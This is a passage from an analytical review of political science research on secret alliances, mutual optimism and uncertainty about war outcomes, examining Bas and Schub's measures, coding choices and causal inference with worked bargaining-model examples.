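| Size of B's secret ally | A's estimate | B's estimate | Sum | Sum without the prior |
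|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| 0.035 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 1.17 |

The sum exceeds one when B's secret ally has capabilities above about 0.035. This is about twice the 0.0168 that A allowed for, because the ally has to offset both A's allowance for hidden help to B and B's allowance for hidden help to A, which A does not have.

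Algebra shows that the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than one when the product of two ratios is above one. Each ratio is a side's actual strength divided by the strength its opponent credits it with. With the ally of 0.05, B has 0.15 and A credits it with 0.1168, a ratio of 1.28. A has 0.10 and B credits it with 0.1154, a ratio of 0.87. The product is 1.11. Secret allies on both sides can therefore create mutual optimism even if neither ally is large enough to do so alone. If A and B each had a secret ally of 0.02, for example, each would put its chance at 0.51.

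This measure improves on power parity because two pairs of states that look equally balanced from outside can have different scores, depending on what the states were hiding. But it still depends on measured capabilities, and therefore on the CINC scores, which predict winners badly.

### What the score leaves out

The prior adds a small, certain amount to B's strength, whereas A faces a small chance of a large surprise. Suppose the uncommitted 0.60 belongs to twelve states with 0.05 each, and each has a 2.8 percent chance of being B's secret ally. There is then a 29 percent chance that B has at least one secret ally. A's average estimate of its chance of winning barely changes, from 0.46 to 0.47, but A now faces the same choice between a low and a high offer as in the ultimatum game. That choice depends on the likelihood and size of the surprise, which the average does not show.

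The score also leaves out the costs of war. A sum of 1.03 would eliminate the bargaining range only if the two sides' combined costs were less than 3 percent of the prize. If war cost each side 10 percent, as in the earlier example, the sum would have to exceed 1.2. War is still possible below that level, as it was in that example. A sum of one is a reasonable cutoff for calling a pair optimistic, but in the bargaining model the risk of war does not jump at that point.

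A single value of φ for the whole period from 1815 to 1956 is also hard to defend. Kuo's figures suggest that governments between 1870 and 1916 had much more reason to suspect secret pacts than those before or after. If A and B allowed for 5 percent instead of 2.8 percent, B's secret ally would need capabilities of about 0.065 to push the sum above one, and the ally with 0.05 would no longer count. Most secret pacts date from the years when suspicion should have been highest, so the measure may count cases as mutual optimism even though the opponent had already allowed for a hidden ally.

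### Coding choices

Bas and Schub counted treaties with both public and secret articles as public. This keeps them out of the secret group, since their public articles tell an opponent that the two states are allies. But the secret articles may contain the most important promises, so some pairs recorded as having no hidden strength may have had some. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller, because they put some of the affected cases in the comparison group. Kuo's figure of more than 80 percent includes partly secret treaties, so there may be many such cases.

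The measure also assumes that allies help, although states break between a quarter and a half of their commitments. In the worked example, this unreliability makes little difference as long as both states discount secret allies equally. If both expect any secret ally to fight only half the time, B expects less from its own ally, but A also makes a smaller allowance for the possibility that B has one. The sum falls only from 1.03 to 1.02. The assumption matters more when a particular ally is unusually unreliable. If B trusts its ally half as much as A would trust a typical one, the sum is 0.98 and there is no mutual optimism.

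A measure of hidden strength must also account for a treaty's conditions. Under the Dual Alliance of 1879, Germany and Austria-Hungary had to help each other with all their forces if Russia attacked either of them. If any other power attacked, they promised each other only benevolent neutrality, unless Russia supported the attacker. A newspaper report of the time, *Austro-German Alliance*, took the other power to mean France. A researcher who adds Germany's army to Austria-Hungary's side in every dispute will therefore count hidden strength in many disputes where the treaty promised no military help. The same problem arises when a state with a purely defensive pact starts the fight itself.

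The Dual Alliance also undermines the assumption that secret treaties stay secret. Germany and Austria-Hungary signed it on 7 October 1879. According to GHDI, Kaiser Wilhelm I told Tsar Alexander II about the treaty in a letter on 4 November. The two governments published part of the text in February 1888 to remove any doubt about its purpose. Russia, the opponent it mainly concerned, had therefore known about the alliance for more than eight years before the public did. Bas and Schub still list it among the secret agreements in their discussion of a case from 1908.

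A leak like this creates mutual optimism in the data where none existed. In the worked example, if A knew about B's ally, which has a strength of 0.05, it would estimate B's combined strength at 0.15 or more and its own chance of winning at 0.40 or less. The two sides' estimates of their own chances would then add up to less than one. If such errors were random, they would make it harder to find a connection between secret allies and conflict. They may not be random, because a government that expects a dispute has more reason to spy on its opponent, and an ally that wants to prevent one has more reason to reveal the pact.

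One treaty can also affect many observations. If Austria-Hungary has a secret ally, the measure can record mutual optimism between Austria-Hungary and each of its opponents in the data, such as Russia, Serbia and Italy, in every year the pact lasts. This is how 36 treaties can produce mutual optimism in 8.1 percent of observations. A mistake about one long-lasting pact is repeated in all those pairs and years.

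## What the secret-alliance study found, and whether it shows cause

Bas and Schub tested whether their score predicted the start of a militarized interstate dispute, using 24,886 politically relevant dyad-years from 1816 to 1923. They used a yes-or-no measure, which records only whether the two sides' estimates add up to more than one, and a continuous measure, which also accounts for how far apart the estimates are.

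With the yes-or-no measure, a pair without mutual optimism had a 2.7 percent chance of a new dispute each year, and a pair with it had a 4.3 percent chance. The 90 percent interval for this difference of 1.6 percentage points runs from 0.8 to 2.5 points. The logit coefficient is 0.49, which means that mutual optimism is associated with odds of a dispute about 1.6 times as high. The coefficient's standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is 0.14. The coefficient is three and a half times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

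A difference of 1.6 points a year adds up over the life of a treaty. If each year is independent, the chance of at least one dispute in ten years, roughly the average length of a secret pact, is 24 percent for a pair with a 2.7 percent annual risk and 36 percent for a pair with a 4.3 percent annual risk.

The result rests on a small number of disputes, however. About 8 percent of the observations, or roughly 2,000 dyad-years, had mutual optimism. An extra 1.6 points on 2,000 dyad-years is about 32 disputes in more than a century, or between 16 and 50 across the interval. The 36 secret pacts in the data run to 1956, but the main sample stops in 1923, so fewer than 36 treaties produced these observations. Researchers often adjust the standard error because the same pair appears year after year, but that adjustment does not account for one treaty affecting several pairs. The true uncertainty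 could be larger than the interval implies.

### The amount of hidden strength matters less clearly

The result for the continuous measure is weaker. Its coefficient is 0.38 with a standard error of 0.20, just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. Bas and Schub acknowledge that it loses significance in some of their checks.

The theory predicts that the amount of hidden strength matters. In the ultimatum game, the more strength a strong type hides, the wider the range of beliefs under which its opponent will risk a low offer. If hidden strength causes disputes, a state with a powerful secret ally should therefore have more of them than a state with a weak one. If quarrelsome states are simply more likely to sign secret pacts, the ally's strength should make little difference.

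Two facts limit what we can conclude from the weaker result. The continuous measure relies more heavily on CINC scores, which predict winners poorly, and a noisy measure usually makes a real effect look smaller. The yes-or-no measure also takes some account of size, because a small secret ally does not push the sum of the two estimates above one.

But the way the yes-or-no measure uses size creates another problem, because the same secret ally can create mutual optimism against a larger opponent but not against a smaller one. In the earlier example, A and B each had capabilities of 0.10, B had a secret ally with 0.05, and the two estimates added up to 1.03. If A has only 0.03 and nothing else changes, A puts its chance of winning at 0.20 and B puts its own at 0.77, so the sum is 0.97. This happens because B allows for the possibility that A has hidden help too, and this allowance is large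 compared with the forces of a small state. In this example, A needs capabilities of more than about 0.054 for B's ally to create mutual optimism.

Pairs coded "yes" on the yes-or-no measure therefore tend to be those in which the opponent is strong. Strong states have wide interests and more ways of reaching each other, so they may have more disputes whether or not anyone has a secret ally. Controlling for the two states' capabilities can help account for this, but the CINC-based ratio is a weak control.

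### A dispute is not a war

War onset was not the main test, and the sample is probably too small to test it well. If the 2.7 percent rate applied to every observation, there would be about 670 disputes. If one in twenty of those became a war, there would be about 34 wars, and only about three would fall among the pairs with mutual optimism if it had no effect. An increase from three wars to five would match the proportional increase in disputes, but no statistical test could distinguish it from chance.

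Disputes fit the theory less closely than wars do, because a threat or a troop movement may reveal hidden strength and so prevent a war. Counting only disputes in which a state used force would be a stricter test, though it would still include brief exchanges of fire across a border. The main result is therefore evidence that having secret allies is associated with more confrontations, but it doesn't show how many of them become wars.

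### States that expect to fight look for allies

A state that plans to attack has a reason to find an ally first and to keep the pact secret until the attack begins. Secret pacts would then come before disputes even if nobody misjudged anyone's strength. Millard suggests that secret allies often agree on how to divide what they hope to take, and that these stakes are more likely to lead to war than those in public alliances, which makes this explanation more plausible. One of his cases is the Molotov-Ribbentrop Pact of August 1939, whose secret protocol divided Poland between Germany and the Soviet Union. Germany invaded Poland nine days after the signing.

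That pact falls outside the main sample, but a few similar ones inside it could have a large effect. Even if secret alliances never caused disputes, the whole 1.6-point difference could arise if some of them were plans to attack within the year. This would take about 33 of the roughly 2,000 dyad-years with mutual optimism. One war can account for several of these, since two coalitions of three states make nine pairs of enemies.

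Bas and Schub ran several checks on this objection and report that the results strongly support the theory. In one, they left out states that had recently signed a secret pact. This should remove most treaties made to prepare an immediate attack, such as those behind the wars of 1859 and 1866. It can't remove pacts between states that expected trouble sometime in the next ten years. A government that sees a rival's army growing may sign a treaty long before it expects to need it, and the army's growth would then be the cause of both the treaty and the later dispute.

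Another check used only defensive pacts. States that want to start a war would usually need an offensive pact, so this check removes some of the most suspicious treaties. But a state looks for a defensive ally when it fears an attack. If the fear is justified, the pact and the dispute will again occur together without the secrecy having caused the dispute.

Bas and Schub also compared allied states only, which addresses the concern that states with any ally, public or secret, are more involved in international conflict than states without one. But public alliances are supposed to deter attacks. If states with secret allies have more disputes than states with public ones, the secret allies may have caused additional disputes, or the public allies may have prevented some. Only the first explanation would support the theory of mutual optimism.

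In Bils and Smith's model, secret alliances also weaken the deterrent effect of public alliances that exist at the same time. They could then increase disputes among states that have no secret alliances. Bas and Schub's comparison group includes such states, so the measured difference would understate the total effect of secrecy.

There is also some reason to doubt that most secret pacts were plans for a particular war. Kuo argues in *Following the Leader* that states copy the alliances of leading powers even when doing so makes little military sense. In 1864, for example, Colombia and Ecuador signed a defence pact that fixed the number of naval forces each would provide, although neither had a working navy. Kuo treats the secrecy of nearly all alliances before the First World War as another example of this copying. If a government kept a treaty secret because that was how governments then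 made treaties, we can infer little about its plans from the secrecy. Imitation weakens the objection about planned wars, but it also means that some secret allies may have had few forces to offer.

### Pacts that do not name the opponent

The most informative check compares secret pacts that name the opponent with those that do not. If states sign secret pacts because they plan to fight, the effect should be largest for the state the pact is aimed at. Bas and Schub found the opposite. The coefficient is 0.83 for pacts not aimed at the opponent, which implies that a 2.7 percent annual risk rises to about 6.0 percent. For pacts aimed at the opponent it is 0.31, which implies a rise to about 3.6 percent.

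This result counts against planned war as the main explanation. It could also fit the theory of hidden strength. A state that knows it is the obvious target may suspect a pact against it and allow for one, while a state that nobody has named as a target has less reason to be suspicious, so a hidden ally would surprise it more.

However, a pact that does not name the opponent may promise no help against that opponent. The Dual Alliance, for example, added nothing to Austria-Hungary's strength against a state other than Russia unless Russia supported that state, so the theory predicts no effect in disputes where Russia was not involved. A large effect in those disputes would suggest that something else about Austria-Hungary, such as its position in the Balkans, explains both its secret treaties and its disputes.

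How to interpret the coefficient of 0.83 therefore depends on what the treaties in this group promised. Some name no opponent because they apply to an attack by anyone, and these do hide strength from every possible enemy. The coefficient supports Bas and Schub if most of the group is like this. If most of the pacts name a different enemy, it looks more like a sign that the signatories were generally prone to disputes.

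The gap between the two coefficients may also be partly chance. If each group contains half of the information behind the overall estimate, the standard error of each coefficient would be about 0.20, and that of the difference about 0.28. The observed difference of 0.52 would then be slightly less than two standard errors. By this rough calculation, there is fairly good evidence that the effect is no larger for named opponents, but weaker evidence that it is smaller.

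### Comparing a pair with itself

Researchers can test whether the signatories were simply prone to disputes by comparing each pair of states with itself over time. They do this with dyad effects, which give every pair its own baseline risk. If Austria-Hungary and Russia quarrelled as often before a secret pact as during it, their record is not evidence that the pact caused quarrels. Dyad effects control for everything about a pair that stays the same, such as a shared border or a long-standing claim to territory.

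The method is weaker when disputes are rare. Pairs that never had a dispute provide no information about what changes the risk, and neither do pairs whose mutual optimism never changed. With only a few dozen treaties, the estimate might depend on a small number of European pairs and have a wide margin of error. Dyad effects also do not account for hostility that grows over time and leads first to a secret pact and then to a dispute.

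Year effects address a different problem, the concentration of secret alliances between 1870 and 1916 that Kuo found. Suppose half of all dyad-years fall in the secretive period, and the risk of a dispute is 4 percent then and 2 percent otherwise. Suppose 15 percent of pairs have mutual optimism in that period and 2 percent at other times, but mutual optimism has no effect on disputes in either period. Pooling the two periods gives a risk of 3.76 percent for pairs with mutual optimism and 2.93 percent for the rest. The difference of about 0.8 points is half the size of the one Bas and Schub reported, and it comes entirely from the timing. Year effects would remove it, because they limit the comparison to pairs in the same year.

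Bas and Schub have deposited their replication data in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so other researchers can estimate models that make comparisons within pairs of states and within years. These comparisons would be more informative than another variation on the treaty coding because they directly address the two most likely sources of error.

### When states create the information gap themselves

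A broader difficulty is that governments choose whether to make secret alliances with future bargaining in mind, so these alliances do not arise at random. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) studies the ultimatum game when private information is also a choice. In the model, B does not know its own strength at first but can spend resources to learn it, for instance through secret exercises or weapons tests. The paper gives the example of Russia's Zapad exercises of 1999, which were held partly to assess how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be. A makes its offer without knowing whether B has learned its strength.

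In a simple example, two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and war costs each of them 10. B's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 70 percent. If B doesn't learn its exact chance, it expects 45 from war and accepts an offer of 45. But learning is also worth the most to B at that offer. Half the time, B would discover that its chance is above 55 percent and that it should fight, which would gain it 7.5 more than the offer on average, so learning is worth 3.75 to it.

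If A is sure that B has learned its strength, its best offer is 50. B then fights only if its chance of winning is above 60 percent, which happens a third of the time, and learning is worth only 1.67. When the cost of learning lies between these two values, B sometimes learns and sometimes does not, and A's offer falls between 45 and 50. Solving the model for four learning costs gives these results:

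| Cost of learning | A's offer | Chance that B learns its strength | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 33% |
| 2.5 | 47.8 | 93% | 38% |
| 3.5 | 45.5 | 87% | 42% |
| 5 | 45 | 0% | 0% |

War happens in this example only if B has private information. Yet in the first three rows, war becomes more likely as private information becomes less common, because A makes a less generous offer when learning is more expensive, which a strong B is more likely to reject. A researcher with data on only those three rows would find that private information is associated with peace, although every war in the data required it.

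Private information can even prevent a war. Suppose B's chance of winning could be anywhere from 25 to 85 percent. If A thinks B knows its own strength, A may offer only 35, because satisfying a very strong B would mean conceding too much. If B doesn't actually know its strength, it expects 45 from war and refuses. If B does know, it accepts when it is weak, which happens a third of the time.

Gibilisco and colleagues conclude that when states create information gaps themselves, correlations between those gaps and war are hard to interpret as evidence for or against bargaining models. They list Reed's article on parity among the studies that look for such correlations. The same reasoning applies to secret alliances, but a secret ally can only add to a state's strength, whereas a state that studies its own forces may find that it is weaker than it thought. Merely signing a pact therefore cannot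 prevent war in the way that private information does in their model.

Models of secret arming are a closer match. Gibilisco and colleagues cite 2008 work by Meirowitz and Sartori in which states that arm secretly do so in a way that deliberately leaves their opponents unsure of their strength. A state might do the same with alliances, and its reasons could bias Bas and Schub's estimate in either direction. If states sign secret pacts when they already expect a fight, the estimate is too high. If they sign them mainly against opponents they would otherwise avoid provoking, disputes would have been rare without the pacts, and the estimate is too low.

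One of the model's results supports the original theory. Greater initial uncertainty leads to more war when it concerns relative military strength, and can lead to more peace only if it is largely about the receiver's private costs of war. Gibilisco and colleagues connect this with research by Tchaouchev (2025) on gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century. He found that uncertainty about the effectiveness of cannons increased conflict at first, and that conflict fell after battles had shown what cannons could do. This evidence is useful because the arrival of a new weapon depends less on one state's plans to fight another than a secret treaty does.

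### The Bosnian crisis of 1908

Bas and Schub illustrate their argument with the Bosnian crisis, which shows how hard it can be to decide what was secret. Austria-Hungary had occupied Bosnia and Herzegovina since 1878, although the provinces still formally belonged to the Ottoman Empire. In September 1908 its foreign minister, Aehrenthal, met his Russian counterpart, Izvolsky, and discussed a deal in which Russia would accept the annexation of the provinces and Austria-Hungary would support the passage of Russian warships through the Turkish Straits. Austria-Hungary announced the annexation in October, before Izvolsky had won the other powers' consent on the Straits.

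Serbia called up troops and demanded compensation, and Russia backed its call for an international conference. The crisis lasted until March 1909, when Germany demanded that Russia accept the annexation. Russia gave way, and Serbia followed about a week later. The episode involved threats and military preparations but no war.

The Austro-German alliance of 1879, which Bas and Schub count among the secret agreements in this case, was no longer secret in the sense their theory requires. For twenty years, Russia had been able to read that Germany had promised to help Austria-Hungary if Russia attacked.

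Russia could not tell from the treaty how Germany would interpret it. The promise applied to a Russian attack, and it was less clear what Germany would do if Austria-Hungary invaded Serbia and Russia came to Serbia's defence. In January 1909 the German chief of staff, Moltke, privately told his Austrian counterpart, Conrad, that Germany would mobilize if Russia did, which went further than a strict reading of the treaty. Germany's willingness to fight was hidden, although the alliance and the size of the German army were public knowledge.

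Austria-Hungary's 1883 alliance with Romania was a better-kept secret, known only to the Romanian king and a few ministers. The treaty also shows how hard it is to sort pacts by whether they name an opponent. It did not mention Russia, but both signatories had a Russian attack in mind. It is unclear how much help the alliance would have brought, since Romania stayed neutral in 1914 and joined the other side in 1916.

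Russia also backed down because its army was weak, which everyone could see. The army had not recovered from the 1905 defeat by Japan and the revolution of the same year, and Russia's ministers knew it was in no condition to fight. They learned from Germany's demand that Germany meant to support its ally, which is what Fearon would have expected leaders to learn in a crisis. The case fits a theory about uncertain third-party support reasonably well, but it is poor evidence that states misjudge each other because of treaties they don't know about.

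### Political change in an ally

Uncertainty about whether an ally will fight can also arise without a secret treaty. DiLorenzo and Rooney (2018), in *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict*, studied how political change in a third state affects relations between two rival states, one of which is its ally. When a new group of supporters brings a leader to power in the third state, the rivals may disagree about what that leader will do. DiLorenzo and Rooney argue that the rivals' estimates of each other's capabilities and resolve are then more likely to conflict, raising the risk of fighting.

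They combined data on changes in leaders' domestic supporting coalitions with data on militarized disputes from 1920 to 2001. Conflict became more likely only when the change occurred in a state allied with one of the two rivals and not the other. The effect was strongest and most consistent when that state was not a democracy.

Both patterns fit an explanation based on private information. A rival allied with the third state probably knows more about what its new government will do than a rival that isn't, but this advantage mostly disappears when both are allied with it, because they have similar access to the government. The effect may be weaker for democracies because outsiders can more easily judge what a democratic ally will do, which would also explain Justin Conrad's finding on democratic allies and parity.

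The study also avoids part of the selection problem, because a state chooses when to sign a secret pact but usually has little control over when its ally's government loses its domestic supporters. Its data begin in 1920 and Bas and Schub's sample ends in 1923, so the two results do not depend on the same few European treaties.

The pattern could have other explanations. An ally's new government may be less willing to honour its predecessor's promises, and both rivals may know it. The opponent could then press its demands while the alliance is weak, because the balance of power has changed rather than because the rivals disagree about it. It might also act quickly because it expects the alliance to recover, which would be a commitment problem. Non-democratic allies could produce a stronger effect here too, if a change of supporters alters their foreign policy more than it does in democracies.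 DiLorenzo and Rooney observe the political change and the dispute, but not what either rival believed in between. Separating these explanations would require evidence that the rivals had different expectations about what the ally would do.

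## When nobody can predict the outcome

A secret pact gives one government knowledge that its opponent lacks. But in many disputes, neither government knows which other states would join a war, so neither can predict who would win. In *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2016), Bas and Schub found that greater uncertainty about the outcome is associated with less conflict. Their study of secret alliances, published the same year, linked hidden allies to more conflict.

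Chance plays a part in every war. Some earlier scholars expected this unpredictability to make states miscalculate and fight more often, while others expected it to make leaders careful. Bas and Schub predicted that states would, on average, respond cautiously. They also thought that the usual stand-ins for outcome uncertainty, such as the number of major powers or the relative strength of two opponents, were imprecise and did not match the theory.

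### Every state that might join

Their own measure covers a system with any number of states. It is high when several strong states have similar capabilities and low when one state dominates. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?*, a summary of the research, describes two versions. "System uncertainty" covers all the states relevant to a possible conflict and gives more weight to the powerful ones. "Regional uncertainty" includes the states in one region, plus every major power and any state that borders either opponent. The five regions are the Americas, Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East with North Africa, and Asia with Oceania.

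This example shows the reasoning behind the measure, but not its formula. State A has a strength of 15 and state B has 5. Every other state decides independently and is equally likely to help A, help B or stay out. The stronger coalition always wins.

| Other states | Their total strength | Chance that B's side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with 1 each | 2 | 0% |
| Thirty, with 1 each | 30 | about 1% |
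| Two, with 15 each | 30 | 33% |

A researcher who looked only at A and B would record the same three-to-one advantage in every row. The other states have the same total strength in the last two rows, but thirty small states mostly cancel each other out, while two large ones can reverse the result. If A's strength were 60 instead of 15, it would win in all three cases, because B and all the other states combined would still be weaker.

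The assumption that states choose sides independently matters because the thirty small states would have the same effect as one large power if they always acted as a bloc. And if everyone knew which side the two large states would join, the outcome would be easy to predict despite the even distribution of power. In his study of wars among the major powers, the political scientist Wayman separated the distribution of power from the way alliances cluster. He found that in the twentieth century, wars were smaller when power was concentrated in two poles, but more likely when alliances formed two camps. For the nineteenth century, the evidence supported only the finding about power. A measure based on capabilities alone therefore leaves out part of what leaders know about the likely sides in a war.

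### How large the reported effect is

Bas and Schub used data on militarized interstate disputes to estimate the probability that a conflict would begin and the number of new conflicts each year. Their controls included distance, shared borders, types of government, rivalry and existing alliances.

Chicago Policy Review reports results for a rise in uncertainty from the 10th percentile, which a tenth of observations fall below, to the 90th, which a tenth exceed.

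| Measure of uncertainty | Outcome | At the 10th percentile | At the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Probability of conflict | 15.6% | 9.7% |
| System | New conflicts per year | about 11 | under 1 |
| Regional | New conflicts per year in a region | starting level | about a quarter of that level |

The 15.6 percent is far above the 2.7 percent annual risk in the secret-alliance study, so the two figures should not be treated as risks for the same kind of pair. In some models relating regional uncertainty to the probability of conflict, the effect was not statistically significant. The review attributes this to suspected misspecification, meaning those models may have the wrong form.

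The two results for system uncertainty are hard to reconcile. A fall from 15.6 to 9.7 percent is a reduction of 38 percent. If the risk for every pair of states fell by that much and nothing else changed, 11 conflicts a year would become about 7, but in the yearly model the number falls by more than 90 percent. The two models need not match exactly, and models of yearly counts usually assume that each step up in uncertainty multiplies the expected number by the same factor, which can exaggerate the difference between extremes. Still, a drop this large suggests that the yearly result also reflects something other than caution.

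### Two centuries of other changes

Growth in the number of states may explain part of the pattern. Standard datasets list fewer than 30 independent states in 1816 and more than 190 today. Because every new state forms a pair with each existing one, a rise from 30 states to 100 increases the number of pairs from 435 to 4,950. The yearly number of disputes would then be about eleven times as high even if the risk for each pair stayed the same. If uncertainty was highest when there were few states, the low number of disputes in those years would look like a very strong effect of caution. A researcher can check for this by counting disputes per pair instead of per year.

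Regional counts have the same problem. Sub-Saharan Africa had about three independent states in 1950 and more than thirty by 1970, so the number of disputes there could rise quickly whatever leaders thought about their chances of winning.

Records have also improved. Researchers are more likely to find a minor border threat from 1980 than one from 1830, when there were few newspapers and many governments kept poor archives. A decade in the early nineteenth century may therefore look peaceful partly because disputes are missing from the data.

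Military technology and organization changed over the same period. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), Fearon describes the nineteenth century as extraordinarily peaceful. He argues, contrary to the usual view, that wars were less frequent when technology and organization gave attackers a greater advantage. If he is right, a period could be peaceful for reasons unrelated to the number of strong states.

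Nuclear weapons might also help explain Bas and Schub's yearly dispute counts, though there is some evidence against this. In *System Uncertainty, Risk Propensity, and International Conflict among the Great Powers*, Huth, Bennett and Gelpi (1992) studied pairs of rival great powers from 1816 to 1975 and found that nuclear weapons had no systematic effect on who started disputes. Bas and Schub's counts also include disputes between smaller states, so this finding does not settle the question.

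Earlier research gives another reason to treat the two centuries separately. Powell (1996) reviewed studies of whether an even distribution of power prevents war and found conflicting results. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that an even distribution was more stable in the nineteenth century and less stable in the twentieth. Other scholars found one effect or the other for the whole period, no effect, or a curved relationship. If the effect can change direction between centuries, an average across both may not be accurate for either.

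More data cannot easily solve this problem. The dispute records begin in 1816, so a study of yearly counts has at most about two hundred observations. The distribution of power also changes slowly, so neighbouring years provide much the same information. Year effects would help to test the result on secret alliances, but they are no use here because a study of yearly counts has only one value of system uncertainty per year.

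Worldwide trends are less likely to distort regional comparisons, because uncertainty can rise in one region while it falls in another. Some regional models found no clear effect on the probability of conflict, which weakens the evidence that uncertainty about outcomes promotes peace. The association may be real, but the fall from 11 conflicts a year to fewer than one is not a credible estimate of the effect of caution alone.

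### How caution could keep the peace

In Fearon's model, leaders may care only about the average result of a war. If so, war is no more or less likely when the two sides are evenly matched than when one is much stronger. Uncertainty about the outcome matters if leaders dislike risk, as the next illustration shows.

Suppose a state's satisfaction from a prize is the square root of the prize's size. A prize of 100 gives 10 units of satisfaction, and a prize of 25 gives 5. A state with an even chance of winning 100 expects 5 units, so it would be just as happy with 25 for certain. The table shows how much two such states would need in order to accept a deal, ignoring all other losses from war.

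| Stronger side's chance of winning | War is worth, to the stronger side | War is worth, to the weaker side | Left to share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 75% | 56.25 | 6.25 | 37.5 |
| 95% | 90.25 | 0.25 | 9.5 |

If the stronger side wins with probability *p*, the amount left to share is 200*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the chances are even. States that dislike risk therefore have more to gain from avoiding a war whose winner they cannot predict.

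But a deal is possible in every row. A 95-to-5 advantage should lead the weaker state to give way, so the advantage alone does not explain a war. Caution can reduce the number of wars only if something else, such as private information, would otherwise prevent agreement.

To see how the two interact, suppose again that only B knows whether it is weak or strong, so A must choose between a low offer and a high one. B's chance of winning is 20 percentage points higher if it is strong than if it is weak. Both sides have the same square-root utility function, and war has no other costs.

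| B's chance of winning if weak or strong | A makes the low offer if it thinks the chance that B is weak is above |
|---|---|
| 5% or 25% | 88% |
| 40% or 60% | 77% |
| 75% or 95% | 43% |

If neither side minded risk and the costs of war were fixed, the cut-off would be the same in every row. With risk aversion, A is much more careful in an even contest than in one where B is the clear favourite, which fits Bas and Schub's prediction. However, A is more careful still when A is the favourite, although that contest is easier to predict. A strong B then asks for only 6 more than a weak one, and A would rather concede that than gamble most of the prize. When B is the favourite, A would have to concede 34 more to satisfy a strong B than a weak one.

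Risk aversion alone therefore does not imply that less predictable wars are always less likely. It also fits poorly with the Chicago Policy Review summary, in which a powerful state is more willing to start a war because it feels sure of winning. In the illustration, a powerful state that makes the offers is the least willing to risk war.

### Prudence is broader than dislike of risk

Bas and Schub call their mechanism prudence, which does not have to mean risk aversion. Chicago Policy Review emphasizes how hard it is to estimate what third parties will do and how costly a war in such conditions is likely to be. It also describes the behaviour as "ambiguity-averse", meaning that people dislike not knowing the odds.

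If a war might spread, even a state that does not mind risk will expect higher costs. Raising each side's expected cost from 10 to 20 widens the bargaining range from 20 to 40 without any change in attitudes to risk. Ambiguity aversion instead works through beliefs about the odds. Suppose each side thinks its chance of winning could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent and judges war by the worst case. Each then values a war over a prize worth 100 at only 30, which leaves a bargaining range of 40 even before counting the costs of fighting.

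If the cost of war explains the statistical result, states should also avoid wars that several great powers would join on known sides, even when the winner is easy to predict. If ambiguity explains it, peace should be more likely when third parties have not revealed which side they are on. An association between conflict and the distribution of power cannot distinguish the two explanations, because having more strong states can both raise the cost of a war and make its outcome harder to predict.

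Leaders may also differ in how much risk they accept. Huth, Bennett and Gelpi found that the effect of the international system on disputes between great powers depended on decision-makers' attitudes to risk. So even if leaders are cautious on average when the outcome is unclear, some may gamble.

Lindley and Schildkraut found that the states that started large interstate wars won 55 percent of the 79 fought between 1815 and 1991, but only 43 percent of the 47 since 1900 and 33 percent of the 23 after 1945. These figures imply a success rate of more than 70 percent before 1900. Yet the rate at which states started wars rose and then held steady, which Lindley and Schildkraut took as a sign of growing miscalculation.

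If outcomes became harder to predict after 1900, cautious states should have started fewer wars. The growth in the number of states weakens this objection, because a steady number of wars each year would mean a falling risk of war for each pair of states. A low success rate for initiators also doesn't show that outcomes were uncertain. If initiators reliably lost two wars in three, predicting their defeat would be right more often than guessing by coin toss. Still, the initiators' record is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders generally become careful when victory is in doubt.

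### Shared ignorance and private knowledge

The finding that uncertainty about the outcome is associated with peace is consistent with the finding that secret allies are associated with disputes. Suppose that A and B each have a strength of 10, and that C, with a strength of 5, might join either side. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength in the war, and A and B are indifferent to risk.

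If A and B both think C is equally likely to help A, help B or stay out, they each put A's chance of winning at 50 percent, the average of 60, 40 and 50. Neither can predict the winner, but their estimates of their own chances add up to 100 percent. If war costs each of them 10 out of a prize of 100, any split that gives each side at least 40 leaves both at least as well off as fighting.

Now suppose that B has a secret treaty with C. B puts its own chance of winning at 60 percent, while A still thinks the chances are even, so the two estimates add up to 110 percent. B needs at least 50 to accept a deal. If A considers a secret treaty unlikely, it may offer 40, and B will fight. The third state and its army are the same in both cases, but only the second case involves private information.

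The evidence in *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* fits this distinction. Political change in a third state was associated with more conflict only when one rival was allied with that state and the other was not, so the allied rival probably knew more.

In *Uncertainty and incentives in crisis bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay show that peace is much harder to guarantee when the two sides are uncertain about each other's strength than when they are uncertain about each other's costs of war. If both know that each has an even chance of winning, both prefer a 50-50 split to war, whatever their secret costs. If strength is secret, there may be no split that both sides are sure to prefer to war, as in the first worked example, where the values that A and a strong B placed on war added up to more than the whole prize.

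Shared ignorance can still lead to war. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) models a government that offers a rebel group a share of a country's resources before either knows how strong the rebels will be. Both sides then learn the rebels' strength together, and either can reject the division and fight. Neither side has private information or dislikes risk, yet when uncertainty is high the government prefers an offer that may end in war.

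Suppose, for example, that the resources are worth 100 and war destroys 20. If each side's chance of winning could turn out to be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, either can expect at most 60 percent of 80, or 48, from war. A 50-50 split will therefore last whatever they learn. If the range is 30 to 70 percent, either side might learn that war is worth 56 to it. No division of 100 gives both sides 56, so none is certain to last.

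The sides could still avoid war if they renegotiated after learning their strength, but Taylor's model rules this out, so the danger resembles a commitment problem. In a war that is merely unpredictable, nobody learns how strong the sides are until the fighting starts. Real crises can fall between these two cases. If A and B reach a deal and a third state then announces which side it will support before either attacks, the announcement ends their shared ignorance and may destroy the deal.

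### Equal pairs in a balanced system

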